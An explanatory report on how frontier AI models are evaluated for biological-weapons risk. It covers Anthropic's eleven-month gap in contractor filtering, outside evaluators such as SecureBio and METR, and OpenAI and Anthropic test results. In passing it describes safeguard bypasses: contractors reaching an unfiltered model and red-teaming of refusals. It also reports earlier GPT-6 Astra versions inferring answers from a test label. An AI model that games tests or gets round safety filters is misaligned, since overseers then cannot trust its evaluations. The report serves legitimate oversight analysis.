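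Anthropic's cases don't measure uplift either, because there was no comparison group and the company estimated Claude's contribution by reading the conversations. In a wider search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

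The company also has incomplete information. It can't follow a user to a competitor's model, and it doesn't keep the content of some business customers' conversations. Governments may know what a military institute is really working on, but they don't see what its scientists ask Claude. Each has information the other needs to judge intent, which is a reason to share it rather than leave the judgement to either alone.

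Some outsiders object to companies making these judgements at all. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called them "value judgments at societal scale" made without democratic oversight, in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). In Bettelheim and Owens's *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026), Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said the public needed to know that someone was reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks.

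### Eleven months without filters

Four weeks before the misuse report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to monitor some of its own contractors. AI companies pay many people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic introduced its biological filters in May 2025 but did not run them on the platforms used for this work until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's coverage of the August risk report.

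The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted a reviewer to dangerous conversations. Outside suppliers, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many of those suppliers couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by the CB-1 threshold. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the suppliers before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

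The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on the platforms. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

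That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would have had an excuse for asking dangerous questions, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found nothing concerning in those 30, but at the 95% confidence level there could still be up to about 34 concerning transcripts among the rest. The search also relied on Claude to recognise dangerous biology, and we can't tell from the published counts how much it missed.

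In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. The company now says the rating should have been low, because it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The specialists who drafted the report, the colleagues who reviewed it and the executives who approved it all missed the error. They had access to every system in the company but hadn't thought to examine this one. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

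In April 2026, an outside tip revealed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, faster than any government tester could have, but the access had been open for several weeks before the tip.

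An outside evaluator testing the public version of Claude would have missed the eleven-month gap too, because the filters were working there. Only an employee, or an auditor with similar access to the company's internal systems, could have found it. Anthropic's policy commits it to reporting such lapses, and it reported this one four months after the gap closed. Thezvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but wouldn't have expected the company to choose to reveal them all. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether other companies' contractors used filtered models or whether nobody has checked.

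## The case for independent outside evaluators

Companies and governments both have a stake in what a test finds. A developer wants to release its model, and the American centre that tests American models also has the job of defending them against foreign rules. Supporters of outside evaluators want someone with neither interest to check the work of both. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that the usual practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", can bias the results. Britain's AI Security Institute argues that third parties' findings carry weight because the evaluators have no conflict of interest, even in choosing which risks to examine. It counts governments among the independent evaluators, though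 not everyone would agree.

Outside groups can also specialise. SecureBio's AI team works only on biology, whereas a government institute must divide its staff among several risks. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the team tripled in size in 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in their safety documents. SecureBio puts the same questions to rival companies' models, so it already provides some of the comparison that supporters of government testing want from a state.

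An outside group can also keep publishing when officials stop, as officials at the American centre have. SecureBio plans to keep releasing its own reports on the models it tests when it thinks they would help transparency. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* cites what happened after Anthropic first released Fable to the public. Officials feared that users would get round the model's safeguards against hacking, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions. SecureBio thinks a similar scramble over biology would be more dangerous because people understand the threat less well. It wants independent test results to be available before officials have to decide.

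### Who should write which test

Few supporters of outside evaluation want outsiders to do all the testing. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo linked to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues consider who should develop each test and compare four approaches. Who should develop a test is a narrower question than who should run it, but the two overlap because interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built.

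| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Information security, independence, classified material | Expensive; doesn't encourage other evaluators |
| Government institutes with contracted experts | Specialist skills, easier oversight, classified material | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants from governments, foundations or companies | More evaluators, replication, room to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
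| AI companies | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

The memo lists eight criteria for choosing who should run a test, though its abstract gives the number as nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, how secret the information is, how urgently the test is needed, and how well the developer's incentives align with preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the test requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else could verify that it works.

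To apply the criteria, a government would first identify who has the skills, clearance, money and access to develop the test. From those candidates, it would choose one that could work quickly and was independent enough for a risk of that severity. A company with a conflict of interest might still qualify if a public body could tell if its test didn't work.

Thurnherr and colleagues consider who should develop two biological tests. The first examines whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced weapons. They assign it to government institutes because developing it could require classified information and deep access to the model. The second is an uplift study of whether a model helps people by providing information that is already public. For this one, they want governments to fund several third parties, and perhaps to require companies to develop tests that others can verify.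 They see value in several groups trying different approaches because few people know how to write biosecurity tests and no one is sure which routes to a weapon matter most.

The memo probably underestimates the cost and access an uplift study requires. It assumes that a study would be fairly cheap to develop and would need little special access unless the developer planned to release the model's weights. That may be true of designing the study, but not of running a laboratory trial, and a trial with the public version would test the model only with its safeguards on. The memo's contributors also have a stake in its recommendations. They include Seth Donoughe, who leads SecureBio's AI team, and a policy adviser at Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, and organisations like theirs could receive the grants it recommends. The memo does acknowledge that third parties may go easy on companies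 they depend on for work.

### The rules SecureBio works under

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test has to show that it hasn't softened its findings in return. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, created the AEF-1 standard for this purpose. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, speakers at the network's public launch included a former acting director of the American government's centre and people from SecureBio, RAND and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

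SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it follows the standard:

- **Access:** SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the company will release, and another without safety filters or training to refuse. If its access was too limited, it says so in its public report.
- **Funding:** Some companies cover the cost of an assessment, and in other cases SecureBio takes no money. It discloses which, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.
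- **Editorial control:** SecureBio chooses the methods and writes the conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to come out, but they can't remove an unfavourable result.
- **Disclosure:** SecureBio lists the tests it ran and the versions it used. It withholds hazardous material and states whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

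SecureBio keeps one set of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the hidden ones, the shared tasks may have leaked into its training. SecureBio gives companies only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular tasks, and it forbids them to train on any of the tests. Where it considers disclosure appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the company's, so that nobody can quote its findings out of context.

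These are good rules, but SecureBio doesn't name an outside body that checks whether it follows them. The rules also bind only the evaluator, so if a developer refuses to supply a version of its model without safeguards, SecureBio can complain in its report or decline the work.

Other evaluators have accepted stricter terms. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly on software tasks, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the page, so readers can take them into account, but they can't know what METR would have written without them.

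### What SecureBio found in two OpenAI models

SecureBio's reports on two successive OpenAI models show how much a tester's findings depend on the version of a model it receives. SecureBio had one week to test GPT-5.5, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous questions, but the model could still refuse to answer them. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's four knowledge tests, except one who had answered only two questions on one test. On a longer test of biological design, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

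Three biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5. They thought the model's caution probably made it less helpful to novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan their work. Some of its refusals contained useful parts of the answer. SecureBio acknowledged that it hadn't systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

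For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version with the trained refusals removed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that Sol outscored every earlier model on three of the four knowledge tests and every human expert on all four. On the hardest test, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have, Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, it recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average.

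The version without refusals also set a record on a sensitive task, using a known approach that SecureBio thought would be inconvenient for a real attacker. If SecureBio had tested only the release version, it would have recorded only a refusal on this task.

SecureBio's biologists judged that Sol provided "meaningful expert uplift" on some tasks that could serve good or bad ends, although it still needed human judgement. Their judgement came from expert red-teaming, which doesn't measure uplift the way a trial would. Scores also depend on when and how a model is tested. An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% on the hardest knowledge test in April, but the later comparison with Sol implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or SecureBio may have used different settings.

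The least favourable result for OpenAI came after it released Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations on June 26. SecureBio tested the model's safeguards with harmless and high-risk questions. Sol answered 99% of the harmless questions correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, treated Sol as High for biological and chemical risk and called its safeguards "our most robust yet".

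Both statements could be true. OpenAI compared Sol's safeguards with its own earlier ones, while SecureBio compared them with the best it had tested. OpenAI may also have changed the safeguards between the limited release and the system card, and SecureBio's score reflects its own view of which questions a model should refuse. But someone who read only OpenAI's description would not have learned that Sol answered about a third of the questions SecureBio considered most dangerous.

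### Reviewing the evidence instead of testing the model

SecureBio's tests produce new evidence about a model. A reviewer checks whether a company's existing evidence supports its conclusion, and needs internal documents and answers from staff more than access to the model. Reviewers can find errors in the company's argument that no test of the model would reveal, but they can't discover an ability that nobody looked for.

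Brundage et al. (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They use the term "frontier AI auditing" for verification based on non-public information. Reviewers without access to that information have to rely on what companies choose to publish. To make those publications more useful, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, covering what a test measures, how the company ran it and how the results affected its decisions.

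METR has shown that a reviewer can reject a company's argument even when the company invited the review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns the risk that AI could automate research, which Anthropic had rated very low for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

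The lowest answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", yet 40% is far too high for a risk that Anthropic called very low. METR also thought that the survey's title and wording might have encouraged people to play down the model's abilities. And it pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument left out.

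METR also found a miscount. Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given answers suggesting that it might, and when Anthropic contacted them to clarify, one never directly answered the question. METR listed this as a significant problem in its original review but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

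METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company. It accepted the low rating only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR was less critical in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which found the evidence on another risk generally clear but suggested more analysis in places.

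METR's review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR began work on March 6 and delivered its final versions on April 27, when the model had been in public use for months. METR's agreement with Anthropic also let the company veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons and says it lacks expertise in those fields, so those sections need a specialist reviewer. SecureBio has written about one of Anthropic's recent risk reports, and outside critics of the company's CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 want similar assessments for all major releases. Anthropic has made only a soft commitment to this, promising to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible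 Scaling Policy v3*.

### Access and fees

Critics object that these groups aren't independent of the companies they check. SecureBio ended its report on Sol by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity to test the model. SecureBio also complains that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what evaluators may test, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. Even without a threat, an evaluator knows that a company might not invite it back after a harsh report. The companies' own Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" as a complement to internal ones, which leaves its members to decide when they are appropriate.

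SecureBio's finances are more open to criticism. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses its tests to several leading developers and has received grants from the companies' forum. It also has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, a contract with the American centre, and a role in another contract with the European Union's AI Office. No single payer controls it, but much of its work depends on staying on good terms with developers and governments.

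SecureBio has also helped make some models safer. In 2025 it gave developers training data and lists of dangerous topics to filter out, and several developers used these in building frontier models. If SecureBio later tests one of those models, it is partly judging its own work. A safeguard built around SecureBio's idea of what is dangerous might also do unusually well on SecureBio's test. Hidden tasks should reveal whether a developer trained on the test questions, but not whether SecureBio and the developer missed the same dangers. A second evaluator with different biologists would be a better check, which is one reason Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to fund several groups.

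Evaluators can refuse company money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Most of its income comes from donors, and a small part from a contract with the EU's AI Office. A grant-funded group can offend a developer without risking its funding, but it may lose that funding when donors' priorities change. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a common fund, paid for by the leading companies, to make smaller assessors less dependent on the firms they evaluate. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes negotiate access and contracts on evaluators' behalf. Either arrangement would make an evaluator's income depend less on pleasing any one company, and government negotiation would also help evaluators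 get access to models.

The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that AI evaluation, a flagship project of the AI safety community, has ended up helping AI companies, and it names METR and the British institute among its examples. A reader replied that the essay did not address evaluators' reasons for their work, and that evaluators' findings had helped persuade governments to pass regulations. METR's review is some evidence against the essay, because a company hoping for an endorsement would not have wanted that review. But a favourable outside report can still reassure the public about a model, even if the evaluator had only a week to examine it.

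### Working without classified information

Outside evaluators generally can't see what intelligence agencies know about attackers or past weapons programmes. Thurnherr and colleagues reply that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance. For example, evaluators can use ordinary scientific knowledge to test whether a model gives good advice on a failed laboratory procedure. Likewise, a working group at NTI (2026), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, aims to make biological evaluations comparable using only lawfully public information and will keep its discussion general.

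Outside evaluators who work only with public information can more easily share methods across borders and publish results. The drawback is that they can measure a model's skill more confidently than they can judge what that skill would mean for an attack. Mueller and Donoughe concede that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk remains an open question. Classified records might show which missing skills held back earlier weapons programmes, and so which scores deserve most attention, but outside evaluators would need a government's help to find out.

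## What company tests have found

OpenAI's first published uplift trial, in January 2024, found no significant biological uplift from its best model. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were treating their leading models as able to help novices make known weapons, mainly because their tests could no longer rule this out. Both companies still judge, on quite different evidence, that their models fall short of the higher thresholds, which are Critical for OpenAI and CB-2 for Anthropic.

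### From no significant uplift to precaution

OpenAI's 2024 trial tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, some people had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between people with GPT-4 and people without it, but the trial was small. A comparison with about 25 people on each side has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The trial could therefore have missed moderate help from GPT-4. Today's models are much stronger, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

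When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections because its tests had not shown that the model was safe, without waiting for them to show that it was dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 was Anthropic's name for the stricter protections it applied to models with roughly the abilities that CB-1 now covers.

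Part of the evidence on Opus 4 came from a planning trial in which people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic would have taken a fivefold increase as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that this would require a score of 125%, which no model could have reached if scores stopped at 100%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. The company also admitted that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translated to the real world.

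Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about *ChatGPT agent*. According to its card, the company treated the product as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could give a novice meaningful help.

But adding protections as a precaution also gives a company less reason to find out how much its model helps, because a more precise measurement then matters mainly if it would let the company relax them. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Mythos 5.1 that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections are already in place. The public therefore knows that the companies can't rule out significant help to novices, but not how much help they think their models give.

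### Epoch AI's critique of the tests

Ho and Berg wrote their analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a few weeks after the Opus 4 decision. They examined the biological tests of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed expert level on most of the public benchmarks, and many benchmarks were close to saturation, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish one model from another.

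Ho and Berg think low scores on these benchmarks would be good evidence that a model adds little risk, while high scores are ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of real laboratory work. One widely used set resembled a science quiz. Another asked models to find errors that its creators had inserted into published procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg had more confidence in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities, even with internet access.

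The companies' other tests were hard to assess because they published so little about them. Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help an attacker, but they did not accept that this explained all the omissions. A company can safely disclose the highest possible score on a test, for example, or who did its red-teaming.

Reporting also varied widely between companies. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reached a similar ranking in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025). It rated Anthropic's reporting as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed, and found nothing from DeepSeek. Some assessments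 appear separately from the model cards, for example in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

Sceptics about AI and bioweapons objected, more basically, that the tests took place on paper. Some laboratory skills come only with practice, and a weapon-maker would also need equipment and somewhere to use it unnoticed. Ho and Berg agreed that the companies' tests barely covered either problem. But they thought sceptics might be overrating manual skill, since virologists didn't generally rank it far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

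Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and nothing available could rule it out. They suggested that companies run more thorough laboratory studies, perhaps every six months, rather than for each release.

Ho and Berg considered the VCT the one common benchmark that was still hard, but Mythos 5.1 has since scored 58% on it, more than two and a half times the experts' average. In response, OpenAI and Anthropic have changed many of their tests. Both have dropped older ones and now use unpublished experimental data that a model can't have memorised, and Anthropic relies more on long exercises with scientists. OpenAI also cites laboratory uplift studies, which partly addresses the objection about paper tests.

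### OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, treats the model as High for biology and chemistry but not Critical. OpenAI theorizes that novices struggle most with laboratory work, especially with fixing procedures that go wrong and with tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. It tests for this with four benchmarks. On three of them, it set the threshold for concern at roughly the score reached by the top fifth of experts. On the fourth, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it used the score experts would get by majority vote.

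| What the test covers | Mark for concern | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images (the VCT) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the mark on three of the four tests, but without an adjustment for refusals, Astra would have passed only two. The difference is the know-how test, which has 60 questions. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so OpenAI gave Astra credit for 16 questions that it refused or didn't fully answer. Excluding those 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the mark. OpenAI also warns that some scores have risen sharply mostly because Astra refuses more often, not because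 its knowledge of biology has improved.

The marks are uncertain because only 12 scientists took the test on unpublished procedures and 19 took the one on published procedures. In a group of 12, the score that separates the top fifth from the rest depends on two or three people, and a different 12 could have moved it by several points. A shift of that size wouldn't change the VCT result, where Astra is far above the mark, but it could affect other results.

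OpenAI describes the High rating as precautionary and says that further laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Because it already treats the model as High, such studies could lead it to lower the rating. It is also considering retiring two of the four tests because models may have saturated them.

For Critical, OpenAI had been using three tests of biological design. It is retiring two of them and has added three new ones, all based on unpublished experiments. In the four tests it now uses, a model has to predict experimental results, such as how a change to a protein affects what it does. Astra fell short on all of them:

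- 0.53 on a test of predicting whether altered viruses used in gene therapy will assemble, against a mark of 0.60
- 0.40 on a test of protein function, against 0.60
- 0.45 on a test of how viruses and their hosts interact, against 0.75
- 12.6 on a test of predicting evolution in viruses that infect bacteria, against 9.4, where lower scores are better

Where OpenAI reported results for both the ordinary model and a version with its trained refusals removed, these are the better of the two. OpenAI concluded from them that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical. By Ho and Berg's reasoning, low scores are more informative than high ones, which supports this conclusion. But OpenAI set the marks for the three new tests with the help of a survey of only 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. The tests also cover only part of the Critical threshold. None of the four directly measures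 whether a model can come up with creative ideas, which OpenAI lists as one of the main obstacles to a novel weapon, or complete the whole engineering process without human help, which is another way to reach Critical.

One of the retired tests shows how a low score can mislead. It presented five candidate proteins, only one of which worked, and OpenAI had set 30% as the score that would raise concern. Astra scored 0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. If one correct choice was enough to succeed, random guessing would have scored about 20%. Results so far below chance suggest that the format or scoring lowered the models' scores, regardless of what they knew about proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of Astra had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test software. It retired the other test because it scored the model's designs using another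 program's predictions, without checking whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

OpenAI's card also includes mixed results from SecureBio. Astra set a record of 57.8% on the VCT but did slightly worse than Sol on a test of knowledge about human pathogens and six percentage points worse on another benchmark. When rebuilding published biological AI tools, Astra recovered 83% of the originals' performance, compared with 69% for Sol. But Sol scored 82% in SecureBio's earlier report, so the two comparisons probably used different tasks or settings, and Astra's gain may be smaller than it looks.

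OpenAI gave Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, the same biological rating in November.

### Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI's. The two companies are in similar positions on CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the threshold and treats it as if it has. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In a third test, on DNA order screening, the model met all the criteria for one of ten targets, far below the level that would have concerned Anthropic. The company plans to drop that test because a design that passes might not work in practice.

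Small differences between models' scores on these benchmarks mean little. Anthropic had recently updated the software it uses to run the VCT. On the new version, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the old version, Opus 5 scored higher, at 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56.

Anthropic's judgement on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, is harder to assess because Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied two of them. In one, a model studies data on genetic sequences of unknown purpose, predicts how well other sequences will perform, and designs better ones. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from among the best American candidates for jobs that combine biology and machine learning. Mythos 5.1's average score was above the 75th percentile of this group on design and above the 90th on prediction, and one of its eight prediction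 attempts beat everyone in the group.

The other Dyno test resembles OpenAI's test with gene-therapy viruses, but the companies drew opposite conclusions from their results. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available AI model of proteins, and Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI set a much higher threshold of 0.60, on a scale where ESM-2 scores 0.29. Astra fell short with 0.53, but would have passed easily if it had only needed to beat ESM-2. The companies' scores can't be compared directly, because OpenAI gave Astra thousands of worked examples and Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 none in the part of the test that counted. But knowing only that one model passed and the other failed would give a reader the wrong idea of their abilities.

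Passing also means different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI uses its marks to help decide whether a model is Critical. Anthropic considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for a decision, and it gave more weight to what happened when people used Mythos 5.1.

Its main human test was expert red-teaming. Specialists worked through possible attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide). Biologists gave a median of 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists rated its help as equal to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0. No expert has given a 4 to this or any other Anthropic model. Anthropic calls these ratings "uplift", but like SecureBio's verdict on Sol,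 they are experts' opinions, not trial results.

A second exercise, run by the outside firm Frontier Design Group with Anthropic, came closer to the question behind CB-2 of whether a model can replace a rare specialist. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with someone experienced in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

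Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model had largely closed the expertise gap with specialists, who were still better at noticing small technical problems. Of the results, this is the hardest to reconcile with a finding that Mythos 5.1 can't replace specialists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But the evidence is weak, because there were only five teams and none worked without the model for comparison.

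Anthropic also had some of its science fellows try to plan an attack. The model contributed a great deal to their designs, but reviewers judged the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the practical details.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because of weaknesses that kept appearing in the human tests. The model combined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and it tended to propose the same design however users phrased the request. It accepted a user's framing of a problem even when it was poor. It almost never invented a reference, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. Its laboratory plans could include guessed figures and ignore limits on staff or space. Experienced users were more likely to catch these errors, while others carried them forward.

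These weaknesses support the judgement, because a team would still need a specialist to catch the model's mistakes. However, most of the human testing used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. If so, the tests made Mythos 5.1 look less capable than it is. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in the judgement. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same broader biological safeguards as Mythos 5, which go further than those on its weaker models.

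Anthropic doesn't test every model this thoroughly. It may skip uplift trials and other demanding work for models that don't advance the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. Its card for Claude Opus 5, for example, has separate results sections for automated biological tests but none for tests with people.

### An outside review of the CB-2 judgement

Outside critics who reviewed the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how the company had come to that conclusion.

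The critics' main objection was that the results depended on so few people. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry. If one in four qualified experts would have given the model the top score of 4, a panel of three would have a 42% chance of including none of them, compared with about 6% for a panel of ten. The fact that no chemist gave a 4 is therefore weak evidence, and their ratings of 3, 3 and 0 show how much the result depends on which experts are chosen. The critics also doubted that such slow testing could keep up with new models. They noted that Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May. OpenAI introduced three for its equivalent threshold in September alone.

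The critics also suspected that Anthropic hadn't got the best performance from the model on Dyno's design task. People could spend up to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of computer time and a million tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for), at a cost of about $50. The critics valued a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the people had received two to ten times the model's resources.

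Anthropic's own results offer some support for this. In another version of the task, the company gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by a different model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but the earlier reports may account for some of the gain, so the experiment doesn't show what extra time alone would have done. A higher score would probably not have changed the decision, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the best people at this task and Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for other reasons. According to Anthropic, better tools and instructions partly corrected the model's weaknesses, but its lack of new ideas persisted. A 16-hour exercise can't show whether a determined team could have overcome that with weeks of work, which is the more important question.

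The critics were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological conclusions. The company had given METR a near-final version of the model to examine other risks. Outsiders did supply evidence for the biological tests. Dyno graded its own task, independent specialists graded the planning exercise and external experts took part in the red-teaming. But Anthropic published no outside opinion on whether this evidence justified its conclusions. The critics wanted an assessor to see the private data, question the staff and then publish a judgement.

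Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and its planning exercise for that release was larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from 16 participants in each of two scenarios, compared with nine people in the single exercise for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have planned the expansion before the review appeared. Mowshowitz, who concentrates on what was new, mentions outside testing of other risks but no outside opinion on biology.

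Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same plans without it, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. Fifteen eight-hour days is 120 hours, seven and a half times the 16 hours participants had. The graders had to estimate this because nobody did the work without the model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it, which is a much weaker claim than that they could never have finished.

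A team of specialists wrote the highest-rated plan, and no plan in the exercises to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but still poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic had reported much the same failings in Mythos 5.1.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Anthropic has not published a feasibility score or a number of working days saved that would put a model over CB-2. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way round the models' remaining weaknesses, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's current tests would reveal this in advance.

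## What government tests have found

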